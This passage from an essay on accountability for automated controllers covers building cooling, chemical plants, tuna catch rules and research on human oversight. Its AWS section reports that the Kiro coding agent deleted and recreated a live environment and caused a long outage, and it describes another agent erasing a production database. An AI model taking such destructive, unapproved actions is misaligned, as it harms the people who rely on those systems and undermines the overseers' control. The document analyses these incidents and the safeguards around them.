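Suppose the water must not rise above 8.0 °C, and the networks' predictions average 7.7 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The controller adds α times the standard deviation to the average. If α is 1, the result is 7.9 °C and the controller may take the action, but if α is 2, the result is 8.1 °C and it must discard the action. Whoever chooses α decides how much risk the building is exposed to, and a manager could approve the 8.0 °C limit without knowing that α exists.

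The developers also retrained the controller every day on the latest data, so the software that somebody approved in July differed slightly from the software running in August. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that the certificate lapse when the agent's technical specification changes. Interpreted strictly, this rule would have required a new certificate for the buildings every day. Approving the training procedure and the limits would be more practical, but then nobody would have approved the particular controller that is running.

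The fallback was the strongest part of the arrangement. Trane's building-management system could switch between the AI and its own rules, and could alter an unsafe command before passing it to the equipment. The experiment ran the two controllers on alternate days to compare them, so staff saw the fallback run the building more often than most organisations would test one.

Over three months at each site, the AI used about 9 percent less energy than Trane's rules at one and 13 percent less at the other, and met the comfort limits about as reliably. These figures come from the developers, but the engineers had tuned Trane's rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the results but treats them as two field experiments, not as evidence of lasting, widespread use.

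### Chemical plants

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, says its reinforcement-learning controller is in lasting use at an ENEOS Materials plant. The software runs a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. An earlier test lasted 35 days, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Yokogawa’s AI Is adopted at ENEOS Materials chemical plant*. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the two companies had agreed to adopt the controller formally after a further trial of almost a year.

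The controller operates two valves. *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by the vendor, Yokogawa, describes it as still in everyday use. A delegation this small is easy to examine, because a forum can ask who allowed the software to move those two valves, and how far. The forum would need to ask more about the goal, because the project set out to maximise both quality and energy savings. When the two conflict, somebody has to decide how much quality to give up for a given saving.

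The companies reported that the controller cut steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control, according to Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, a reprint of their press release. This figure is not directly comparable with the 9 and 13 percent in the buildings, which already had a well-tuned automatic controller.

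Yokogawa gave its software a much larger role in its next major deployment. In October 2025 the company announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses a chemical called an amine to strip corrosive gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering reports that Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, checked their reliability and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. The companies introduced the agents in three phases. In the first results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and around 5 percent less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

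The companies also listed a significant fall in manual intervention by operators as a benefit. It may well be one, since a steadier process needs less correction. But operators also intervene less when they have stopped looking for errors, and the number of interventions alone doesn't show which is the cause.

Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* repeats Yokogawa's definition of such software, which includes an ability to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". That phrase does not define an operating envelope, though it may accurately describe a learned controller. Somebody at the plant still has to decide which unfamiliar situations the agents may handle and how to recognise those they may not.

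### The AWS outage of December 2025

Commands to computing infrastructure can take effect within seconds, and a single set of permissions may cover an entire live system. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business, failed while engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper account from February 2026, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, the coding tool, to make certain changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software set-up in which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's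 permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior AWS employee said that in at least two outages engineers had let the AI fix a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon said in a public statement that the interruption was caused by "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to the company, it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon added that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and called this a problem of access control, not AI autonomy. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless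 someone changes that setting, and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

In both accounts, an engineer using Kiro had too much power over a live system. Amazon knows what happened, but it sells Kiro and so has a reason to protect the product's reputation. It called the interruption brief without giving its length, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and some may have had a grievance. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, describes scepticism among staff about a reported target for 80 percent of developers to use AI coding tools every week.

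They differ more sharply over the other outage. The newspaper reported that it involved a second AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The denial therefore concerns only where the outage happened.

### Whose error it was

By the Financial Times's account, the main responsibility lies with whoever decided to let an agent inherit an engineer's permissions without the usual second approval. The engineers chose to let Kiro work unsupervised, but the company's arrangements allowed them to.

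Amazon says the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. That does not necessarily mean the engineer made a mistake, although "user error" seems to suggest it. The mistake may have been made by whoever assigned the permissions or whoever should have checked them. Amazon has not said who configured the role. If the engineer did, the phrase is fair, although it would still be unclear why nobody reviewed the change. If an administrator or an automated process did, "user error" describes a failure in how AWS manages access.

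Amazon is right that permissions and autonomy are different, as Feng and colleagues also argue. If the newspaper's account of the deletion is correct, the outage depended on both. Narrower permissions would have blocked the command, and a request for approval would have given someone the chance to refuse it. The AI still matters even though a person could have made the same deletion, because an agent might make such mistakes more often. If, hypothetically, an engineer with excessive permissions deleted a live system once in 10,000 tasks and an agent did so once in 1,000, the same misconfiguration would be ten times as dangerous with the agent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but it published no figures.

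If Kiro asks before every action by default, either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had turned that setting off, and neither account makes clear which. In the first case, a person at least had the command on the screen and can explain why they accepted it. In the second, the agent was acting without review, and the forum should ask who changed the setting and who had allowed engineers to change it. The senior employee's remark about engineers not intervening fits the second case better but does not prove it.

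Responsibility is much clearer in a smaller accident that Nolan (2026) describes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. A set-up mistake on his new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as something it could safely delete, and it erased a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes, which removed his safety checks. He could account for what happened because he had chosen the agent's permissions and decided when it had to ask him first.

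Many people at AWS shared those choices, but they all worked for one company, which was both the provider and the operating organisation. AWS owed its customers an explanation whichever account is true. The wording would matter more if Kiro did the same thing at another company, because the "user" would then be AWS's customer. The same explanation, which shifted responsibility only within Amazon, would then shift it from Amazon to that customer.

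### The safeguards that followed

Amazon introduced additional staff training and mandatory peer review for access to *production* (the live systems that customers use). The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with a simple user error. The suspicion is reasonable, but the measures are weak evidence for it, since careful companies tighten their procedures after almost any incident, and Amazon says that is why it did so. The peer review rule also covers people working without AI, which fits Amazon's view that access was the problem.

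Peer review might have stopped the deletion if a colleague had to approve each destructive command. Amazon's statement mentions only review of access, which allows a range of actions without showing the reviewer each one. Work often goes unchecked elsewhere too. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for checking code.

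After a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, had planned to require more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied adding an approval rule for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews and written documentation before changing any of 335 critical systems. These accounts could be consistent if the reset applied to all changes, whether or not AI had helped write them.

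Amazon says AI played a part in only one of the March outages, and that it only gave advice. An engineer followed a wrong answer that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer can explain the change, but a record that listed only who made it would omit whoever let the wiki go out of date and whoever connected the AI tool to it.

AWS has continued to extend Kiro's independence. In August 2026 it launched a system for round-the-clock programming, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026). A company that runs agents overnight must keep a reviewer on duty, hold risky changes until morning, or let them go ahead unreviewed. If it leaves this choice to a default setting, it may not learn which option is in effect until after an outage.

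## How a fixed rule sets the catch of southern bluefin tuna

The members of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) spent nine years working out how a formula should set their catch before adopting one in 2011. The formula, which is the controller here, is public and uses no machine learning, and anyone with the data can check its result. The system it controls is a population of fish that nobody can count, spread across the southern waters of three oceans.

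Southern bluefin tuna fetches high prices as sashimi, especially in Japan. Catches peaked at about 80,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025). By 2011 the spawning stock had fallen to an estimated 3 to 7 percent of its original size, according to CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011).

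### Why the members stopped negotiating the limit

CCSBT gives four reasons why its earlier way of setting catch limits broke down. Scientists were very unsure how large and productive the stock was, disagreed about how to find out, and used rival methods to assess it. The members also had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a catch limit. A government that wanted a larger catch could favour whichever assessment supported it, and nobody could prove that assessment wrong. Tsuji (2005), in *Development toward the New Management Scheme for Southern Bluefin Tuna*, says the dispute eased mainly because of an independent advisory panel and the members' agreement to adopt a *management procedure*.

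A management procedure fixes in advance the data that scientists will use, how they will analyse them and how the result will change the catch limit. Members can agree on all this without agreeing how many fish there are. Before choosing a procedure, they asked in August 2011 for results from twelve variants, according to CCSBT's *Report from the Special Meeting of the Extended Commission*. The variants combined two rebuilding deadlines, two ceilings on how far the limit could move and three rules for the first increase, so each government could see roughly what it stood to gain or lose.

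Members also stood to lose much of their catch if they failed to agree on a procedure. Under a 2009 resolution described in CCSBT's *Adoption of a Management Procedure*, they would cut the limit to between 5,000 and 6,000 tonnes if they had no procedure by 2012, unless a new stock assessment led them to decide otherwise. The limit in 2010 and 2011 was 9,449 tonnes. Members adopted the "Bali Procedure" in October 2011 and set a limit of 10,449 tonnes for 2012.

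### Three estimates of the stock

In 2019 the commission adopted a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, which has guided the limits since 2021. It uses three data series, each covering a different part of the population.

*Gene tagging* estimates the number of two-year-olds. Scientists take a tiny tissue sample from thousands of young fish and release them alive. A year later they sample three-year-olds from the harvest and look for matching DNA. Fewer matches mean a larger population. CCSBT gives the estimate as

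*N = T × S ÷ R*,

where T is the number of fish tagged, S the number sampled at harvest and R the number of matches. In 2016 the figures were 2,952 × 15,389 ÷ 20, or about 2.27 million fish. The relative error is roughly 1 ÷ √R, so with only 20 matches it was about 22 percent.

Close-kin mark-recapture tracks the size of the adult population. Geneticists compare tissue from adults caught on the Indonesian spawning grounds with tissue from juveniles caught off southern Australia to find parents and their offspring. They also look for half-siblings among the juveniles. The more adults there are, the rarer such pairs become. *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025* (Hillary, Preece and Davies, 2025) reports that the search had found 119 parent–offspring pairs in 197 million comparisons by 2025. A simple population model uses both kinds of pair to estimate the trend in the spawning stock.

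The third series is the catch rate of Japanese longline vessels, which fish with long lines of baited hooks. If crews catch more tuna for the same effort, there are probably more tuna. But crews choose where to fish, so scientists use a statistical model to correct for place and season and to estimate the catch rate in areas where nobody fished.

### From the estimates to a limit

The formula is

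*new limit = current limit × (1 + catch-rate term + close-kin term) × gene-tagging factor*.

Scientists ran it in 2025 to recommend a limit for 2027 to 2029, starting from 20,647 tonnes.

| Series | Value in 2025 | Range that leaves the limit unchanged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene tagging, weighted five-year average | 1.83 million fish | 1.0 to 2.6 million | factor of 1 |
| Catch rate, four-year average | 1.99 | 0.45 to 1.42 | +0.36132 |
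| Close kin, trend in spawning adults | slightly above the required growth | none, only a threshold growth rate | +0.00841 |

The catch-rate term was 0.9 × (1.99 ÷ 1.42 − 1), or about 0.361. The full multiplier was 1.36973, which would have raised the limit by about 7,634 tonnes. The procedure allows no change of more than 3,000 tonnes, so the recommended limit was 23,647 tonnes. A change must also be at least 100 tonnes. The natural reading of this rule is that a multiplier of 1.003, which would add 62 tonnes, leaves the limit unchanged.

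The ceiling also applies to cuts. Suppose the average number of two-year-olds fell to 500,000 and the other two terms were zero. The gene-tagging factor would be (0.5 ÷ 1.0)^1.5, or 0.354, and the formula would give a limit of about 7,300 tonnes. But the largest permitted cut would only lower the limit from 20,647 to 17,647 tonnes for three years. That protects fishing companies from a sudden loss, but it could also delay a necessary cut. For Atlantic bluefin tuna, ICCAT (2023) chose to allow increases of up to 20 percent and cuts of up to 35 percent. A 35 percent cut to the southern bluefin limit would be 7,226 tonnes.

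The formula also becomes much less responsive once the estimated spawning stock has recovered to a set level. The 0.9 in the catch-rate term then drops to 0.005, and with that value the catch rates of 2025 would have added only 41 tonnes. Somebody had to choose the 0.005, as somebody chose α for the building controller, but this number is published in a table, and any member can challenge it.

### Testing on many possible stocks

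To choose between candidate rules, the commission's scientists built a set of *operating models*, simulated tuna populations that differ in their assumptions but are all plausible given past data. They tested each candidate rule in these models over decades of simulated fishing. The computer generates the data that monitoring might produce, including errors, and the catch limit is calculated from those data using the rule. Simulated boats remove the fish, the population responds, and the cycle repeats. A rule that does well in most of the models is a reasonable choice even if nobody knows which one resembles the real ocean.

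The scientists adjusted the Cape Town Procedure until half of the simulated stocks reached the main target by 2035. That target is 30 percent of the stock's original *total reproductive output*, a measure of spawning capacity that gives older fish more weight. The procedure also had to give a 70 percent chance of reaching 20 percent of the original output by the same year. These probabilities are policy choices, and the members accepted an even chance of missing their main target.

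Some tests were deliberately difficult, with several poor years for young fish or misleading catch rates. According to *Meta-rules* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2020), the Cape Town Procedure left more fish than its rivals in the worst simulated outcomes. It was also the least likely to require a cut in the catch soon after an increase.

Every three years the committee separately assesses the real stock, but it does not use that assessment to calculate the catch limit. This separation provides only a partial check on the procedure, because both rely on the same family of operating models, and a wrong assumption shared by all the models could distort both.

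The 2026 assessment put the stock at 28 percent of its original reproductive output, up from 23 percent in 2023. CCSBT gives a range of 21 to 37 percent, which it describes in one place as a 95 percent interval and in another as the 10th to 90th percentiles. CCSBT now expects to meet the 2035 target by 2028. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) puts the low point on the same measure at 10 percent, in 2009.

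The recovery fits the simulations, but there is no stock fished without the procedure to compare it with. Some biologists also dispute the goal. Spencer Roberts, a marine ecologist quoted by Mongabay, called stabilising the population at 70 percent depletion a "sad conservation goal". He objects to the goal the governments set, so a better formula would not address his complaint.

### Departing from the rule

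The procedure comes with *metarules*, which set out in advance what to do when the formula may no longer be safe to follow. They cover *exceptional circumstances*, which are conditions outside those in which scientists tested the procedure. Examples in CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* include a catch rate outside the range that covered 95 percent of the simulated values and new knowledge that would appreciably change the operating models. Missing data can also count if the formula cannot be calculated without them.

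The Extended Scientific Committee looks for such circumstances every year. If it finds any, it judges how serious they are and advises the Extended Commission, where the members' governments decide what to do. The committee may recommend collecting more data, reviewing the procedure or changing the limit. If the danger is that the limit is too high, the formula's figure becomes an upper bound, and an urgent new assessment determines the size of the cut. The committee also reviews the procedure every six years, with the next review due in 2027.

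The metarules explicitly exclude "tinkering", or small adjustments to the catch limit the formula produces. The simulations tested the formula exactly as written, so they provide little evidence about the effects of adding, say, a negotiated 300 tonnes. Allowing members to adjust the limit each time would also return them to bargaining over it. Anyone who wants to depart from the formula must present evidence for doing so to the scientific committee before the governments consider it.

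The governments have more freedom than the scientists. The 2011 resolution required them to follow the procedure unless they decided otherwise because of information the procedure did not already include. Mongabay reports that since 2021 the commission's rules have also let them consider data from the sashimi market and from Australian tuna ranches. Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts, which wants members to adopt the scientific advice automatically, told Mongabay that members had so far kept to the procedure's limits. Automatic adoption would shut out commercial pressure, but it would also let governments blame the formula for a limit they no longer had to approve. Requiring governments to publish their reasons for any departure might address much of the worry about commercial pressure.

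### The loss of the aerial survey

The Bali Procedure relied on a survey by spotters in aircraft to estimate the number of young fish. That survey ended in 2017, according to *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna* (Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh, 2025). Without it, the commission could not keep running the procedure as scientists had tested it.

Members had agreed to calculate each limit a year before it took effect, so they calculated the limit for 2018 to 2020, 17,647 tonnes, in 2016, while the survey was still running. This gave the scientists time to find a replacement for the survey. A gene tagging pilot had already begun in 2016, and the committee recommended switching to that method, with a new procedure built around it, rather than guess at the missing survey data. The commission adopted the new procedure, called the Cape Town Procedure, in 2019.

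Final testing of the repair delayed the next calculation from 2019 to 2020, using up the spare year before the new limit had to start. By then gene tagging had produced only three annual estimates for what should have been a five-year average. None of the three data series was grounds for changing the limit, so it stayed at 17,647 tonnes until 2023.

In 2024 the commission cut funding for gene tagging. The scientists declared an exceptional circumstance and warned that if the changes lasted, they would require a new procedure and new tests. In October 2025 members restored full funding, but only for 2026. The governments whose fleets catch the tuna also decide whether to pay for the count, so they can weaken the rule without voting against it.

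### A catch-rate series nobody fully trusts

A wrong input is harder to notice than a missing one. In 2019 the committee questioned a very high Japanese catch rate for 2018, and in 2020 its experts found the cause. Japanese boats were fishing in fewer places, and the statistical model had predicted implausibly high catches for the areas they had not fished. The experts had an interim correction, but they still used the flawed series that year because they had tested the procedure with it and not with the corrected one. The decision was defensible, since the flawed figures left the limit unchanged and the corrected ones would have raised it slightly. A new series, supported by new simulations, followed in 2022.

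Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, found that predictions for unfished squares were high again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and that the latest catch rate was at the edge of the tested range. They judged that the danger to the stock was low, because the trend was upward, but that the effect on the recommended catch limit was high.

Almost the whole increase depended on the catch-rate series, the one the scientists trusted least, although the ceiling would have absorbed a moderate error in it. Working backwards through the formula shows that the series' four-year average could have been as low as 1.64, about 18 percent below the reported 1.99, and the ceiling would still have produced 23,647 tonnes. Below 1.42, the catch-rate term would have disappeared and the formula would have added only about 174 tonnes.

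In 2026 the committee declared the 2025 catch rate an exceptional circumstance but kept its recommendation, and that October the governments adopted a catch limit of 23,647 tonnes. The new stock assessment supports their decision, which would have been harder to justify if the catch rate had been the only evidence of recovery.

### Who answers for what

| Matter | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|
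| The rule | The scientists who designed and tested it, and the governments that chose its targets and adopted it |
| The data | The members that collect them, and the commission where it pays for the work |
| The advice | The Extended Scientific Committee |
| The final limit | The Extended Commission |
| Catches within the limit | Each member, for its own fleet |

The scientific committee makes recommendations by consensus but also reports majority and minority views, according to CCSBT, so a government cannot easily claim that nobody warned it. ISSF's *Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna* states that the commission agrees on measures by consensus or unanimous vote. Any member can therefore block a catch limit, and when the commission fails to act, each government can blame the others.

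That happened in 2025, when members were due to adopt the limit for 2027 to 2029. CCSBT's *Provisional Agenda* (2026) records that they could not reach a decision and postponed it for a year. Governments had stopped fighting over how many fish there were, but they still disagreed, mainly about national shares, which the formula does not set. Indonesia, whose waters contain the spawning grounds, wanted at least 3,000 tonnes a year, or 15 percent of the future limit. Japan replied that shares should mainly reflect each member's past contribution to managing the stock.

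Accountability in Bovens's sense, which means answering to a forum and possibly facing consequences, is strongest for individual members. According to CCSBT, Indonesia exceeded its allocation, and its payback plan cuts its catch by 91.3 tonnes a year until the end of 2026. The commission as a whole is much less accountable, because observers and an independent performance review can criticise it but cannot impose a lower limit. Whether anyone must pay for damage to the stock is a separate legal question.

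### Could a learned controller do the job?

In *Deep reinforcement learning for conservation decisions* (2022), Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues trained a neural network to set quotas in a simple fishery model, and it learned a nearly optimal policy. They warned that using such methods on real ecosystems would be far harder. In *Pretty darn good control* (2023), Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used a more complicated model with three interacting variables. Their controller was more profitable and more sustainable than any policy of constant fishing pressure, and its policy was simple enough to interpret as a control rule.

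These results come from simulated fish populations, and constant fishing pressure is easier to outperform than the Cape Town Procedure. Still, they suggest that if people can translate what a network has learned into a short rule, they can publish, test and adopt that rule without using the network to manage the fishery.

Simulation testing can still be used where no such translation exists. The Cape Town formula has only eighteen fixed numbers, which limits how closely anyone can fit it to the quirks of the operating models. A network may have many thousands, so the testers would need to keep some operating models hidden during training. They would also have to freeze the network afterwards. Developers retrained the building controller every day, so any test results would have been out of date within a day.

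Outsiders can also catch mistakes in the tuna formula. The appendix to Hillary and colleagues' report prints the lower catch-rate threshold in one place where the upper one belongs. A reader who follows the printed version gets a term of 3.08 instead of 0.36 and can see at once that something is wrong. Readers can't check a network's weights in a comparable way. But the catch-rate problem arose in the statistical model that prepares the data, so a readable formula can still depend on a calculation that few people understand.

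The difference in speed is the larger obstacle. The two tuna procedures have set catch limits for six three-year blocks, from 2012 to 2029, while Google's cooling software makes six decisions in half an hour. A committee cannot review each of those decisions, so a fast controller would need software that checks whether its inputs are within the tested range and switches to a fallback if they are not. Slow decisions also suit the tuna, which live a long time and change in number gradually. The 2029 limit relies on a count of two-year-olds that ends in 2023, and relying on data that old would be reckless for a power grid.

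False catch reports would mislead either a fixed rule or a neural network. Unreported catches between 1989 and 2005 still cast doubt on the historical catch rates. For the Cape Town tests, the scientists assumed that up to 1,000 tonnes of small fish and 1,000 tonnes of large fish went unreported each year. The two genetic series are also harder to falsify than a logbook. A network trained only on honest simulated reports would have no such protection.

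The data can also drift without any dishonesty. Preece and colleagues note that larger quotas may lead crews to keep small fish they once released. That raises the recorded catch rate even if the tuna population has not grown, which can raise the next quota. A learned controller rewarded for large catches might exploit this loop, and its developers would not notice if their simulator left out how crews behave.

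Conditions outside the tests remain the hardest case for both the fixed rule and a learned controller, because a range check works only on things that somebody measures. The effect of missing years of data on the Cape Town Procedure is still unknown, according to CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025), although the formula gives those years zero weight. A fishery that wanted to try a learned controller could keep a published rule running alongside it. Managers could keep the controller's catch limit within, say, 1,000 tonnes of the rule's, and return to the rule whenever an input left the tested range.

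## What a human supervisor can and cannot do

Governments have about a year to question a tuna catch limit before it takes effect, but the operator at the water utility had sixty seconds. Many AI policies still assume that a person in her position can prevent harm. Some researchers have worked out what that would require of her, and others have given people faulty advice or work to check and counted the errors they caught.

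### Four conditions for a stop button to work

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They consider a supervisor effective if and only if she has enough *causal power*, *epistemic access*, *self-control* and *fitting intentions*. How much of each is enough depends on the job.

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. The utility's operator has it if pressing her button holds the pressure at 4.2 bar, but not if the button only sends a request to the controller's own software and that software has frozen. Sterz and colleagues call an option that has no effect a "pseudo-option", and their examples include broken stop buttons and workplaces that ignore the supervisor's input by default. Halting a whole production line is a real option, even though it is costly.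 Extreme time pressure can also remove causal power, because a working button is useless if the operator has only a fraction of a second to press it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The utility failed to give its operator this access. She knew what the button did, but she could not tell which of about forty changes warranted pressing it.

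Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the job. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight becomes ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person cannot help losing focus. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. Fixing both problems is mostly up to whoever designs the shifts.

The last condition, fitting intentions, means the supervisor wants to reduce risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. If the utility paid its night shift a bonus for low electricity bills, every veto could cost the operator money. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention, but that a supervisor who must file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs through to avoid the paperwork. The utility could correct this by also asking the operator to explain a random sample of the changes she accepts.

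Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. If so, the operator who could not have known about the pipe was not an effective safeguard, and the utility cannot blame her for the burst. But their argument would also excuse a supervisor whose ignorance is her own fault, for example because she skipped the training on the warning signs.

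Supervisors who meet all four conditions still make mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore treats the risks of human intervention, like those of the AI, as something oversight should reduce. Suppose one change in a thousand is dangerous, and an operator blocks 90 percent of the dangerous changes and 5 percent of the safe ones. Over 10,000 changes, she stops nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 500 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 percent of her interventions stop a dangerous change. A manager who looked only at that figure would tell her to intervene less, which would be bad advice if a needless veto costs a few pounds of electricity.

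### The practice that automation removes

Operators can also lose the ability to intervene after years of not needing to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before AI controllers existed. She observed that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

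Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sets it swinging. Bainbridge argued that after years of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Taking over is also harder because something has usually gone wrong by then and the plant needs unusual handling.

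A supervisor of an automated plant will know less about its current state than a manual operator would. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act within a minute cannot do that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

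Monitoring is no easier. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a controller speeds up the pumps to compensate for a growing leak, the pressure looks normal until the pumps can go no faster.

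Companies install an automated controller because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" where human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly failures develop. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the plant should do it automatically. If failures develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and nobody should build it if no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The Iberian blackout came close to this case. For slower failures, she recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators. The trial in the two buildings did neither. Alternating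 the AI with Trane's rules kept the fallback in working order, but both were automatic, so the operators got no practice at manual control.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators intervene so rarely. She gave no figures for how fast skills fade, but an operating organisation could measure this by timing its staff on a simulator every few months. The fall in manual intervention that Yokogawa and Aramco reported would be a good reason to do so.

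In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents repeatedly ask users to approve actions, and users who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. If developers later train models on those approvals, careless supervision could also affect how future agents behave. This is a position paper, and its evidence on lost skills comes largely from settings outside control rooms, such as office work and programming. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that developers add deliberate points of friction and that employers rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue.

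Some operators resist automation by switching it off. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night staff switched the process to manual unless managers were present. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) similarly claims that facility managers will disable a system they do not trust. Switching to manual loses any savings from the automation, but it would have kept the night staff practised at running the process by hand.

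### A measure of the operator's influence

An operating organisation might want to know how much its supervisors actually decide. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of human causal responsibility based on *entropy*. Entropy expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time has about 0.08 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The measure is

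*Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)*.

Z is the action finally taken, and Y is everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once that person knows Y. In the model, only the human can account for the remaining uncertainty, so the human share is the ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z). It is 0 if Y completely determines the action and 1 if Y has no bearing on it.

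Suppose a controller recommends raising the pressure half the time and holding it the other half, and an operator makes the final choice. She follows the recommendation except in a randomly chosen fraction p of cases. Both actions remain equally common, so H(Z) is one bit and the score is simply

*H(Z|Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*.

For p = 0.2, this is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.72.

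| How often she departs from the recommendation | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The operator does nothing useful in any of these cases, because she departs from the recommendation at random. Yet her score rises as she becomes more erratic, reaching its maximum when her choice is effectively a coin toss. If she always does the opposite of the recommendation, her score returns to zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her action. An operator who checks every recommendation and rightly accepts them all also scores zero, the same as one who is asleep. If she overrides the controller once in a thousand times, preventing an accident each time, she scores about 0.01.

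These results follow because the formula measures how much of the variation in the actions comes from the person, whether or not her choices are good. A company that rewarded operators for high scores would encourage them to intervene needlessly.

Douer and Meyer avoid the problem in their example by assuming a rational operator. In their model, a weapon system classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and a person with separate information makes the final decision. She departs from the machine's classification only for good reason, so the score reflects what she contributes. It drops below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and it is close to zero once the machine is more than three times as good. If the two are equally able, she scores 40 to 60 percent when both are good at the task and 60 to 80 percent when both are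 poor, since a poor machine adds little to her own judgement. Her score can also rise when she weighs the possible errors very differently from the designers, because she then relies less on a machine that is better than she is.

The model has other assumptions that a real control room may not satisfy. The person and the machine must behave in a statistically stable way, which excludes a controller that its developers retrain every day. In the weapon example, the operator knows how reliable the automation is, and her information is independent of the machine's. The model also leaves out time, so an operator who must approve each action can receive the same score as one who can only veto it, even though that difference may decide the outcome when the operator has sixty seconds to respond.

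Douer and Meyer call the model an initial step. It describes an average over many situations, so it cannot show who caused a particular burst main. It can still reveal a mismatch between an operator's duties and her actual influence. If the pumps would have run almost exactly the same for a year without her, the utility should not describe her as the one who decides. She might still be worth having for the one night when she is right and the controller is wrong, but a yearly average is a poor way to measure that benefit.

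### Experiments with wrong advice

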